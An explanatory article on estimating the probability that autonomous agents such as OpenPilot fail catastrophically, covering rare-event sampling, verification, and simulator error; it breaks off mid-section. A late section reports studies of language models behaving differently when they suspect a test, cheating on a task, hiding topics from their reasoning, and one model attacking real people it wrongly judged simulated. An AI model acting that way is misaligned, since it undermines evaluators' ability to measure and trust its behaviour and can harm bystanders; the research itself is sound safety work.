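# Estimating the probability that an autonomous agent fails catastrophically

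## What is being estimated: how often an agent fails in its usual environment

Failure-probability estimation is a way to measure the safety of an autonomous agent, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Examples include software that drives a car, a controller that lands a rocket, and a language model that operates other programs. Engineers run the agent in a simulation of the conditions it normally meets, vary those conditions at random, and estimate the probability that something goes badly wrong. This probability is usually tiny for an agent good enough to deploy, so much of the subject is about estimating it with a practical number of simulations.

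### The formula

The number is

$$p = P_0(f(X) < \gamma).$$

$X$ stands for the environment parameters, the random quantities that define one simulated test, such as the weather, where each car starts and how the other drivers behave. A run is one complete simulation of the agent under a given $X$. The safety score $f$ assigns each run a number, with higher values meaning safer, and a run that scores below the threshold $\gamma$ counts as an adverse event, or failure. The base distribution $P_0$ is a probability distribution over $X$ that is meant to represent typical operation. The failure probability $p$ is the chance that a test drawn at random from $P_0$ ends in failure.

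Suppose $P_0$ has a density $p_0$, a function whose integral over any region gives the probability of landing in that region. Then

$$p = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) < \gamma\}\, p_0(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X) < \gamma\}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible settings and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The integral adds up the probability of every setting in which the agent fails. The right-hand side is the same quantity as an average, which is why the fraction of failures in a large random sample of runs approximates $p$. Nobody can work out the integral with pen and paper, because nobody knows in advance which settings fail. For each $x$ one has to run the simulation and look.

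*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem using a base distribution, a score, a threshold and a simulator. The agent has no separate symbol because it is part of $f$. Computing $f(x)$ means setting the simulator to $x$, letting the agent act, and scoring the result. The agent is therefore a black box, tested only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs, so a large neural network is no harder to handle than a page of hand-written rules. The failure probability $p$ depends on the whole setup, not just the agent, so the same software can have a different $p$ under a different base distribution or score.

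Some papers use $<$ in the formula and others use $\le$. The choice matters only if $f(X)$ equals $\gamma$ with positive probability. A continuous score normally doesn't, and Sinha and colleagues explicitly assume this, but a pass-or-fail score can. For example, if a failed run scores 0, a successful one scores 1 and the threshold is 0, then $<$ gives $p = 0$ for every agent, however often it fails, while $\le$ gives the true failure rate.

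### The OpenPilot test

OpenPilot is Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system for highways. By 2019 it had driven over 10 million miles in more than 4,500 vehicles, but no one had released rigorous statistics on its safety. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and estimated its failure probability.

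Each run put six vehicles, one of them driven by OpenPilot, on about a kilometre of highway: a straight stretch, a right-hand bend and another straight. Runs ended after ten seconds or at the first crash. The environment had 426 parameters: 4 for the weather, 18 for starting positions and speeds (three per vehicle), and 404 for the behaviour of the other five drivers. Those 404 are weights in the last layer of a neural network that imitates human drivers, so drawing new values for them somewhat changes how the five drivers behave.

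The safety score was the minimum time to collision. Take OpenPilot's car and one other vehicle at some moment $t$, suppose that both keep their present velocity, and ask how long it would be before their outlines touch. Call this $T_i(t)$ for the $i$-th vehicle. The score is the smallest value over all vehicles and all moments of the run:

$$f(X) = \min_t \min_i T_i(t).$$

Norden and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 seconds, which includes both crashes and near misses close enough to count as extremely dangerous.

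The result was about 1 failure in 10,000 runs, which they convert to one per 1,250 miles. They took their reference value from roughly 160,000 ordinary random runs (naive Monte Carlo) and compared it with a rare-event method that needs far fewer. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the reference value is based on only about sixteen failures, so it is approximate.

The failures fell into four visible clusters, which differed in the weather and the relative speed of the vehicles. Two clusters had direct sunlight on the camera, and the other two had rain. Crashes were glancing at low relative speeds and violent at high ones. The vision system's estimates of the cars ahead and the lane edges became very uncertain in sunlight and in heavy rain.

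Norden and colleagues looked at the debugging output of one sunlight crash and found that the failure came from the way the vision system and the planning module worked together. The vision system had correctly reported a large uncertainty about the position of the car in front. The planning module then used the average of the possible positions, which had shifted well forward, and accelerated into the car. Each module behaved defensibly given its inputs, so an engineer who tested either one alone would not have found this failure.

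CARLA did not model radar, which most OpenPilot cars use alongside the camera, so a real car might have avoided some of these crashes. The estimate also depends on the weather in $P_0$, which came from a formula that produces rain in about 42 percent of runs, far more than on most highways. Norden and colleagues put the median likelihood of the rain failures at twice that of the sunlight failures, but that ranking depends on the formula as much as on the software.

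### Where the formula comes from

Structural engineers used this formula before it was applied to driving software. Their safety score is a "limit-state function" $g$. Under the usual convention, given in *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012), the structure is safe where $g$ is positive and has failed where $g$ is zero or less, so the failure probability is $P[g(X) \le 0]$, an integral over the failure domain. This is the formula above with $\gamma = 0$ and the $\le$ sign. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, uses the opposite direction, counting a failure when some response of a building, such as the displacement of its roof, exceeds a critical value. The random inputs are the building's geometry, its materials and the loads on it, such as earthquake shaking. Here too, each evaluation takes a lot of computation because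 it requires a detailed computer model of the structure.

The sampling methods came from physics. Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, Nick Metropolis and their collaborators developed the Monte Carlo method for problems such as the diffusion of neutrons. Importance sampling draws tests from a distribution with more failures, then corrects for the change. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (Andral, 2022) traces it to a 1949 paper by Herman Kahn, who belonged to a group studying how thick shields weaken neutrons and gamma rays. Very few particles get through a thick shield, so a straightforward simulation spends nearly all its computing time on particles that don't. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) credits multilevel splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, to Kahn and Harris, who studied particle transmission in the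 1950s, and to Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth, who studied the shapes of polymers.

The driving industry has since taken up these tools. Practitioners who contributed to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for automated driving, said they already use similar techniques and complained mainly about the number of environment parameters.

### Verification, falsification and the likeliest failure

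Estimating $p$ is one of several things a tester can do with an agent and a simulator. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define three tasks for black-box systems and set them apart from formal verification, which aims at proof. In the notation used here:

| Task | What comes back | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
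| Formal verification | A proof that $f(x) \ge \gamma$ for every $x$ in a stated set, or a counterexample | A mathematical model of the agent's internals (a "white box") and an exact specification |
| Falsification | Some $x$ with $f(x) < \gamma$ | A black box |
| Most-likely-failure search | The failing $x$ with the highest density $p_0(x)$ | A black box and $P_0$ |
| Failure-probability estimation | The number $p$ | A black box and $P_0$ |

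Verification gives the strongest answer and asks the most in return. Aircraft collision avoidance supplies a good example, because one version of the software there is a neural network small enough to analyse. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a property that a verification tool can check: when two aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below, the network always recommends an upward manoeuvre. "Always" there covers every input that fits the description, including those no tester would think to try. For large networks such proofs are mostly out of reach, and a network that reads camera images raises the further difficulty of stating the property at all. (What is the exact mathematical condition for "there is a pedestrian in this picture"?)

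Falsification takes far less computation, and it may be enough for a developer who only wants to find bugs. But it ignores $P_0$. The space of physically possible human driving contains many ways to cause a crash that almost never occur, and a search that rewards only low scores will collect them. Norden and colleagues complain that the resulting mass of exotic scenarios gives developers little idea what to fix first. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that the common falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. A search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety, but the tester can't tell how strong that evidence is.

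Searching for the most likely failure uses $P_0$ again. Norden and colleagues objected that the versions of this search available to them needed a white-box model of the system. Corso and colleagues, surveying a wider range of algorithms, treat it as a black-box task. Either way, the search returns a single scenario, which can mislead. Only the integral distinguishes an agent with one fairly likely failure and no others from an agent with ten thousand slightly less likely failures that together matter much more.

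*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) argues that estimating the failure probability $p$ also accomplishes the other two black-box tasks, falsification and finding the most likely failure. To estimate $p$ when failures are rare, a method has to generate many failures. Any one of them solves the falsification problem, and the one with the highest density is a candidate for the most likely failure. The argument is sound but limited, because the method only has the failures its sampler found. If the sampler misses an entire region of failures, the estimate of $p$ will be too low and the supposed most likely failure may be the wrong one.

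In aviation, Katz and colleagues describe a validation effort for collision avoidance that combines estimation, searches for likely failures, formal methods and flight tests. They note that estimates and searches give no guarantees because they do not cover every possibility, whereas formal methods give guarantees under stated assumptions. Moss and colleagues report that their estimation method is helping to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of machine-learning components in an autonomous cargo aircraft.

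### Why ask for a frequency at all

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) argue that for driving, it is better to ask how likely a system is to fail than to seek a proof that it won't, even if a proof would be the stronger result.

Their argument starts from the fact that other drivers cause crashes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) had already given the standard example, in which a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another car from driving into it. So for every driving policy (the rule that takes the car from what it senses to what it does), there is some situation $x$ in which the car crashes. An attempt to verify that the car never crashes must then end in a counterexample, and falsification succeeds, even for the best policy. Neither result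 distinguishes a careful driver from a reckless one. The failure probability does, because the reckless driver crashes in more of the situations that actually come up.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye had instead proposed to prove that the car never *causes* an accident, using formal rules about who is to blame. They had little faith in statistical validation, partly because of the mileage it requires and partly because they considered a simulator as hard to validate as the driving policy itself.

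O'Kelly and colleagues reply that blame is hard to define formally. Suppose an out-of-control truck is approaching from behind and the car escapes by running a red light, harming no one. A specification that forbids running red lights would class this as an error, so it needs an exception, and the exception needs limits that depend on how much danger the manoeuvre created for people nearby. O'Kelly and colleagues expect such specifications to keep growing, contradict themselves and rest on somebody's subjective view of fault. A failure probability does not require a definition of blame. A crash that the car could not have prevented still counts, but only in proportion to how often that situation arises.

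The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, at least for driving, where other agents can do anything. In a more limited environment, a universal claim may well be true and provable, like the one about the upward manoeuvre. The second half is weaker. If blame is left out, even a perfect driver has $p > 0$, and someone who sees only $p$ can't tell how much of it better software would remove. O'Kelly and colleagues mention the option of building blame into the safety score $f$, but defining $f$ then raises the same difficulties about the red light.

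There is also a good reply on behalf of verification, and O'Kelly and colleagues grant it. A proof holds for every $x$ in the set it covers, whatever the probabilities. If the car moves to a city with twice as much rain, the old estimate of $p$ is out of date, while a theorem about the braking controller is exactly as true as before. Verified components therefore remain evidence of safety when the environment shifts, which is just when an estimate under the old $P_0$ loses its footing. (O'Kelly and colleagues answer that their search still turns up dangerous scenarios when $P_0$ is inaccurate. That is true, but it is a point about finding failures and does nothing for the estimate.)

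How widely the reply applies depends on whether the components add up to a safe whole and whether the shifted environment stays inside the set that the proof covers. The OpenPilot crash in sunlight gives reason to doubt the first, because it arose from the interaction between two modules. Sinha and colleagues tested the second on Mountain Car, a toy problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. Earlier researchers had proved that a neural-network controller for it reaches a reward above 90 from every starting position in a certain interval, provided that the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random push at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the problem's units of velocity, and simulated 50 million runs. The controller failed with probability $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

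The proof was correct, but the states it verified form only a line in the plane of starting positions and velocities, and a car with any nonzero starting velocity is outside that line. One could even find the result encouraging, since the controller failed in only about 16 runs in a million on states the proof never covered. But nobody could have predicted from the proof that the figure would be 16 rather than 16,000. It had to be estimated, and the estimate holds for the particular spread of velocities that Sinha and colleagues chose.

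## The simulator and what it must reproduce

The OpenPilot figure of one failure per 1,250 miles describes simulated miles, and it applies to real highways only if several conditions hold. The parameters $X$ must determine everything that happens in a run. The agent in the simulator must be the one people will use. The physics and sensors must be accurate in the situations where the agent fails, the other drivers must react as people would, and the run must last long enough for a failure to develop. No simulator meets all of these conditions exactly, so the figure's reliability depends on how large an error each shortfall causes and whether anyone can measure that error.

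### Making a random agent repeatable

Writing the score as $f(X)$ assumes that the same $x$ always produces the same run. Corso and colleagues make this assumption explicit by holding the system and the environment fixed, so that only disturbances can change the outcome.

Many agents break the assumption that the parameters determine how a run ends. A language model normally picks each word by a random draw, and a driving system whose modules run in parallel can behave differently depending on which message arrives first. The environment can also be random. In the highway simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built, the parameters select a model of human driving, but that model outputs a probability distribution over actions, so two runs with identical parameters can end differently.

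Norden and colleagues suggest letting $f$ itself be random in such cases. A simpler repair is to move the randomness into $X$. Computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic algorithm that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. So let $X = (E, U)$, where $E$ holds the weather, the starting positions and so on, and $U$ is a random seed independent of $E$. Together they fix the run, and $f(E, U)$ is an ordinary function again. The failure probability becomes

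$$p = P_0(f(E,U) < \gamma) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(E)\big], \qquad r(e) = \mathbb{P}(f(e,U) < \gamma),$$

where $r(e)$ is the chance that the agent fails in situation $e$. A situation no longer simply passes or fails. It contributes to $p$ in proportion to how often it comes up and how often the agent fails in it.

Testers should fix the seed when debugging, so that they can reproduce a failure, but using the same seed in every run is a mistake when estimating $p$. Suppose a dangerous merge comes up in one run in 1,000, and the agent mishandles it with probability 1/10, depending on a single random draw. The true $p$ is then $10^{-4}$. If every run uses the same seed, that draw comes out the same every time, so the estimate converges to zero for nine seeds out of ten and to $10^{-3}$ for the rest.

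Seeds also make it hard to search for failures by slightly altering earlier runs, because changing a seed by one gives an unrelated stream of random numbers. Putting the individual random draws into $X$ works better, because the search method can then change one draw and keep the rest.

Sometimes the tester can't control the randomness, for instance when a company hosts the agent and doesn't let outsiders set the seed. Counting failures in fresh runs still works, since each run uses new random numbers, but the tester can't repeat a failed run.

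### What changed when OpenPilot moved into a simulator

OpenPilot normally runs on a dashboard device with its own camera and processor. Norden and colleagues wrote TestPilot, a modified copy that runs on ordinary servers, gets its images through a fake camera driver and takes the time from the simulator's clock. TestPilot uses OpenPilot's original neural networks but differs from it in several other ways.

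In the car, OpenPilot's modules send each other messages without waiting for replies, so the order in which the control components execute can vary. TestPilot forces them to execute one after another, which makes the runs more repeatable but changes the agent under test. A crash that requires a message order TestPilot never produces has probability zero in the simulator. To make the runs both repeatable and realistic, a tester would have to measure the delays in a real car, draw simulated delays from the same distribution and include them in $X$.

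The simulator also replaced OpenPilot's low-level controller, which adjusts the steering and throttle 100 times a second to follow a desired state that the planning module updates 20 times a second. Simulating 100 steps a second would have taken too long, so the simulator ran at 20 and tracked the desired state itself. The result therefore covers OpenPilot's perception and planning with a substitute controller, and the runs would not show failures caused by the real one, such as overshooting on a wet bend.

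The simulation had no radar, which probably makes the estimate too high, but the absence of a human driver matters more. In a real car, OpenPilot disengages when its monitoring camera detects that the driver has stopped watching the road. The simulation had neither this monitoring nor a driver to take over, whereas a real crash usually happens only when the software fails and the driver doesn't correct it in time.

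Comma AI claimed one disengagement per hour of driving in 2018, which gives some idea of how often drivers correct the software. Norden and colleagues quote this claim with strong caveats because the industry has no agreed definition of "disengagement". An hour is about 45 miles at the simulation's average speed, so drivers took over far more often than once per 1,250 miles, though surely in many cases where nothing would have happened. The 1,250-mile figure describes the software with nobody supervising it, which is useful to know but is not how people are supposed to use OpenPilot.

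These changes don't all push the estimate in the same direction, and nobody has measured how big their effects are.

### Sensors, physics and the reactions of other drivers

A simulator has to be accurate in the conditions where the agent fails, which for OpenPilot are low sun and heavy rain. It can render trees badly if no failure depends on them. Whether the sun blinds a real camera at a given angle depends on the lens, the exposure control and the windscreen. A simulator whose glare is too strong could get $p$ wrong by a factor of ten even if it reproduced every dry, overcast drive perfectly. A good match between simulated and real driving on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence about $p$.

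Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic rendering engine or unrealistic models of human behaviour. A search can even make the agent look worse than it is, because an algorithm that looks for low scores will also find those caused by flaws in the simulator. Engineers can catch some of these false failures by watching the recordings. Missed hazards are harder to catch, because a hazard that the simulator can't produce never appears in a recording.

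Other drivers pose a further problem because their behaviour depends on what the agent does. If a tester fills the road with recorded traffic and the agent brakes where the original driver didn't, the recorded car behind will drive into it. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in public highway videos, so that the simulated cars respond to the agent during the run. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the imitating network trains in simulation while a second network learns to distinguish its driving from the real thing. They chose this method because networks trained simply to copy recorded actions do badly in situations that the recordings lack.

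Earlier researchers had checked that models of this type match human drivers in speed, acceleration, lane changes, hard braking and collision rates. That is good evidence for ordinary traffic. It's weaker for the last second before a crash, which highway videos rarely contain. O'Kelly and colleagues also note that the data offer no insight into how people interact with autonomous cars. If the simulated drivers brake too late, $p$ comes out too high, and if they swerve too skilfully, it comes out too low. (Which kinds of driver appear on the road, and how often, is a separate question about $P_0$.)

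### How long a run has to last

The OpenPilot runs lasted at most ten seconds. At about 20 metres a second, a car covers 200 metres in that time, a fifth of the simulated stretch of road. Norden and colleagues multiplied 200 metres by 10,000 runs to get their 1,250 miles.

This conversion assumes that all ten-second stretches of driving are equally dangerous, which could be wrong in two ways. The simulated cars start at random positions and speeds, and some of these combinations might lead to a crash within two seconds even though they would never occur in real traffic. Doubling the length of the run would then add few failures, and the true distance between failures would be longer than 1,250 miles. On the other hand, some failures might take longer than ten seconds to develop. For example, a small error in the estimated position of the camera might build up over several minutes, and the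 run would end before it did any harm.

A tester can check how the danger is spread over a run by simulating some runs at twice the length. If the danger is spread evenly and failures are rare, the failure probability should roughly double. If the probability hardly changes, most failures come from the starting conditions, and if it more than doubles, the original runs were too short.

### Sampling error and simulator error

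Write $p_{\text{sim}}$ for the exact failure probability in the simulator, $p_{\text{real}}$ for the one in the world, and $\hat p$ for the estimate from $N$ simulated runs. Then

$$\hat p - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat p - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}).$$

The first bracket is the sampling error. With ordinary random runs, its typical size is $\sqrt{p_{\text{sim}}(1-p_{\text{sim}})/N}$. For OpenPilot, with 160,000 runs and a failure probability of about $10^{-4}$, the error is about 25 percent of $p_{\text{sim}}$. Sixteen million runs would reduce it to 2.5 percent.

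The second bracket is the simulator error. It doesn't depend on $N$, so more runs don't reduce it, and the radar is still missing after sixteen million of them. A confidence interval computed from the simulated runs accounts only for the first bracket, so it can be very narrow and still be far from $p_{\text{real}}$. Better sampling methods estimate $p_{\text{sim}}$ with less computation, but they don't bring it closer to $p_{\text{real}}$.

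### A bound on the real failure probability

Real tests can supply information about the simulator error. Let $S = f(X)$ be the simulated score and $R$ the score that the deployed agent would get in the same conditions in reality. Pick a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and suppose that the real run fails, so $R < \gamma$. Either the simulated score is also low, with $S < \gamma + \varepsilon$, or it is at least $\gamma + \varepsilon$, in which case the two scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Every real failure falls into one of these cases, and the probability that at least one of two events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

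$$\mathbb{P}(R < \gamma) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(S < \gamma + \varepsilon) \;+\; \mathbb{P}(|R - S| \ge \varepsilon).$$

The first term on the right needs only the simulator. It is the failure probability at a stricter threshold, which includes a safety margin for modest simulator errors. The second term is the probability of a large error. (The argument uses only errors in which the simulated run looks safer than the real one, so a tester who wants an upper bound can ignore the rest.)

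A larger $\varepsilon$ makes errors above $\varepsilon$ less likely, but it also raises the first term. In the OpenPilot experiments, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds increases the failure probability from about $10^{-4}$ to about $10^{-3}$. Allowing the simulator to be wrong by up to 0.7 seconds therefore multiplies the estimate by about ten, before adding anything for larger errors.

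The second term causes more trouble. To estimate it, someone has to draw conditions from $P_0$, run each test both in reality and in simulation, and compare the scores. Suppose that 1,000 such pairs show no large discrepancy. If the true probability of one is $q$, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent pairs is $(1-q)^{1000}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the $q$ that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

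$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

The limit is about $3/n$ for $n$ clean pairs. With 1,000 clean pairs and a simulated failure probability of $10^{-5}$, the bound on the real failure probability is still about 0.003, which is 300 times as high. Reducing $3/n$ to $10^{-5}$ would take about 300,000 real tests.

Without a simulator, a thousand real tests with no failures would show, by the same calculation, that $p_{\text{real}}$ is below about 0.003. The paired tests already include a thousand real tests, so if none of those failed, the simulator does not tighten the bound. A tighter bound requires an assumption about the discrepancies, for example that large ones don't occur in conditions similar to the tested ones.

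Real tests are more informative about the failures that the simulator does predict. Engineers can recreate 100 simulated near misses on a closed course and count how many are dangerous in reality. If only 20 are, the simulator is too pessimistic about those situations. Norden and colleagues recommend real-world testing to confirm simulated evidence, and a modest number of tests can do that for the predicted failures. But these tests don't help engineers find real failures in runs that the simulator scores as safe, because nobody knows which runs to recreate.

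### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

Real tests can also correct the simulated estimate directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms that pick up and move objects. Researchers in this field usually report a success rate based on 20 to 40 real trials. Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but their lighting, textures and friction differ from reality. The method, SureSim, measures the average difference between real and simulated results in a small number of paired trials and adds it to the simulated average.

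In terms of failures, let $Y$ be 1 if the real run fails and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be the same for the simulated run. With $n$ paired tests and $N$ additional simulations, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j}_{\text{simulated failure rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - Z_i)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

On average the first part equals $p_{\text{sim}}$ and the correction equals $p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{sim}}$, so the sum is right on average however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator only makes the estimate noisier. Its variance is

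$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - Z)}{n},$$

compared with $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$ for the real tests alone. With enough simulations the first term disappears, and the method helps if $Y - Z$ varies less than $Y$ does.

If a robot fails 30 percent of the time and a simulator matches the real outcome in 90 percent of trials, with its errors split evenly between false alarms and missed failures, then $\operatorname{Var}(Y) = 0.21$ and $\operatorname{Var}(Y-Z) = 0.10$. The combined method therefore needs fewer than half as many real trials for the same variance. In practice, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials. They use a stricter standard than comparing variances: their confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials and require only that the scores lie in a known range. They also show a case where the simulator differs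 so much from reality that using it brings no benefit.

The method needs real failures to work. Suppose the simulated failure probability is $10^{-5}$ and there are 1,000 paired tests. There is about a 99 percent chance that none of the paired simulations will fail. If none of the real runs fails either, every $Y_i - Z_i$ is zero, so the correction is zero and the formula returns the simulated estimate unchanged. This is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the same data would be nearly as likely if $p_{\text{real}}$ were ten times higher and the simulator missed most of the failures. Even then, the expected number of real failures in 1,000 tests would be only 0.1. With no failures in the real runs, the 95 percent upper limit on $p_{\text{real}}$ is still about 0.003. If one paired simulation does fail while its real run succeeds, which is unlikely, the correction is $-0.001$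 and the estimated probability is negative.

A very good simulator would still, in principle, reduce the number of real tests needed. If it predicted nine in ten of the real failures, and only one in ten of its predicted failures were false alarms, the variance would fall by 80 percent, so the same precision would take a fifth as many real tests. Estimating a $p$ of $10^{-5}$ to within about 25 percent would then take 320,000 real tests instead of 1.6 million, which is still a large number.

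*Sim2Val* (2025) describes a related method for driving and reports larger savings in real-world testing. It pairs recorded drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes and uses the simulated scores as a control variate. If the paired scenes are easier in simulation than the average simulated scene, the method makes the real-world estimate less favorable, on the assumption that the recorded drives were also somewhat easier than average. For the closest distance to other road users at intersections, 138 paired drives plus 781 extra simulations gave as narrow a confidence interval as 807 real drives alone.

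That result is for the average of a continuous measurement, and it depends on a correlation above 0.9 between real and simulated scores. Ordinary drives largely determine both the average and the correlation. A simulator can track the distance between cars almost perfectly over thousands of uneventful drives and still miss the few that end in a collision, so the sixfold saving doesn't apply to estimating the probability of a crash.

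Two papers analyse the limits of these corrections. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the ideal simulator for SureSim differs from reality by the same amount in every trial. A constant error is harmless even if it is large, because a few pairs are enough to measure it. When failures are rare, the difference is zero in nearly every trial, but the few exceptions may account for most of $p_{\text{real}}$. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) adds that simulating more trials doesn't bring proportional gains in accuracy while real data are scarce, because increasing $N$ doesn't reduce the variance term that contains $n$. The paper also suggests that a varied set of deliberately inaccurate simulators, which has worked well for training robots, might help in evaluating them. How to choose and combine such simulators is still an open problem.

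### Agents that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that the agent does not react to being in a simulator. OpenPilot drives differently in CARLA only because its inputs and some of its components differ. A language model can also notice signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and act on them. The simulated and deployed agents then behave differently even if their software is identical.

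Let $r_{\text{sim}}$ be the share of simulated runs that the agent treats as tests, and $r_{\text{real}}$ the share of real runs. Suppose it fails with probability $a$ when it treats a run as a test and $b$ when it doesn't, and that $a$ and $b$ are the same in both settings. Then

$$p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}} = (r_{\text{sim}} - r_{\text{real}})(a - b).$$

Recognising simulated runs as tests biases the estimate only if the agent's probability of failure changes when it believes it is being tested. Suppose an agent treats 90 percent of simulated runs and no real ones as tests. If it fails with probability $10^{-5}$ when it believes it is being tested and $10^{-3}$ otherwise, the simulated estimate is about nine times too low.

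There is now considerable evidence on whether models recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests language models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties are weakening that overseers rely on to follow what AI agents are doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

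A model can consider the possibility without believing it, so 96 percent is not an estimate of $r_{\text{sim}}$. A low figure would not be reassuring either, because testers learn whether a model recognises a test largely by reading its written reasoning, and a model could act on signs of a test without mentioning them. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models need written reasoning less and less. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

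The difference in behaviour, $a - b$, is harder to find in published results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5.2, notes that 43 percent of the audit transcripts got a score meaning that test awareness shaped a concrete choice by the model. For the three earlier models in the comparison, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic didn't report whether those choices were safer or more dangerous than they would otherwise have been, or by how much, so we can't use the 43 percent to correct an estimate of $p$.

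Two experiments measure a change in behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an extra line at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the extra line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The results come from one artificial task and a few days of work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The model may also have taken some runs without the extra line for tests, in which case the full effect of recognition is larger than these numbers suggest.

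*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in actual use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to respond properly. All six models did worse in the tests, so for these models and decisions, an estimate from the tests would overstate the failure rate. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the objective it was given was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and actual use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

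These findings are less contradictory than they look. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned a benchmark and said that it measured behaviour, which nearly reveals the objective. The effect may depend mostly on what the model thinks the test is about. If so, the single number $a$ is too simple, and the sign of the error can change between tests. A tester can't make a simulated estimate safe by adding a fixed allowance for recognition.

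The share $r_{\text{real}}$ isn't zero either. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through the software they maintained. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other companies. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real, because a model that makes this mistake about real people could make it again after release.

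Building tests from real use, for instance by replaying actual conversations, can make an agent less likely to recognise them as tests. Developers can also measure the gap between its behaviour in tests and in production, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track. This works for decisions that come up often enough in production to have a measurable success rate. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, checking whether the agent behaves as it did in the test would take several hundred thousand real runs, and someone would have to be able to recognise the failure in any of them.

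## The distribution over typical environments

A tester who chooses a base distribution $P_0$ is claiming that conditions occur with those frequencies in the real world. If one simulated run in ten takes place in rain, the tester is claiming that one real trip in ten does too. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the failure probability $p$ is meaningful only to the extent that someone can estimate $P_0$.

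$P_0$ is occasionally known exactly. Sinha and colleagues tested two agents on a racing game that builds each track from 12 random checkpoints, each with an angle and a radius. Those 24 numbers are $X$, and $P_0$ is the distribution the game draws them from. For a real highway or airspace, someone has to build $P_0$ from data and guesswork, and any situation they leave out gets probability zero. Sinha and colleagues assume that $P_0$ is known, while Norden and colleagues call building and validating it an open research question.

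### The 2018 highway model

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six cars, one of them driven by the agent under test, on about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. In the table, $B$ stands for a draw from the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is $6u(1-u)$, which peaks in the middle and falls symmetrically to zero at both ends.

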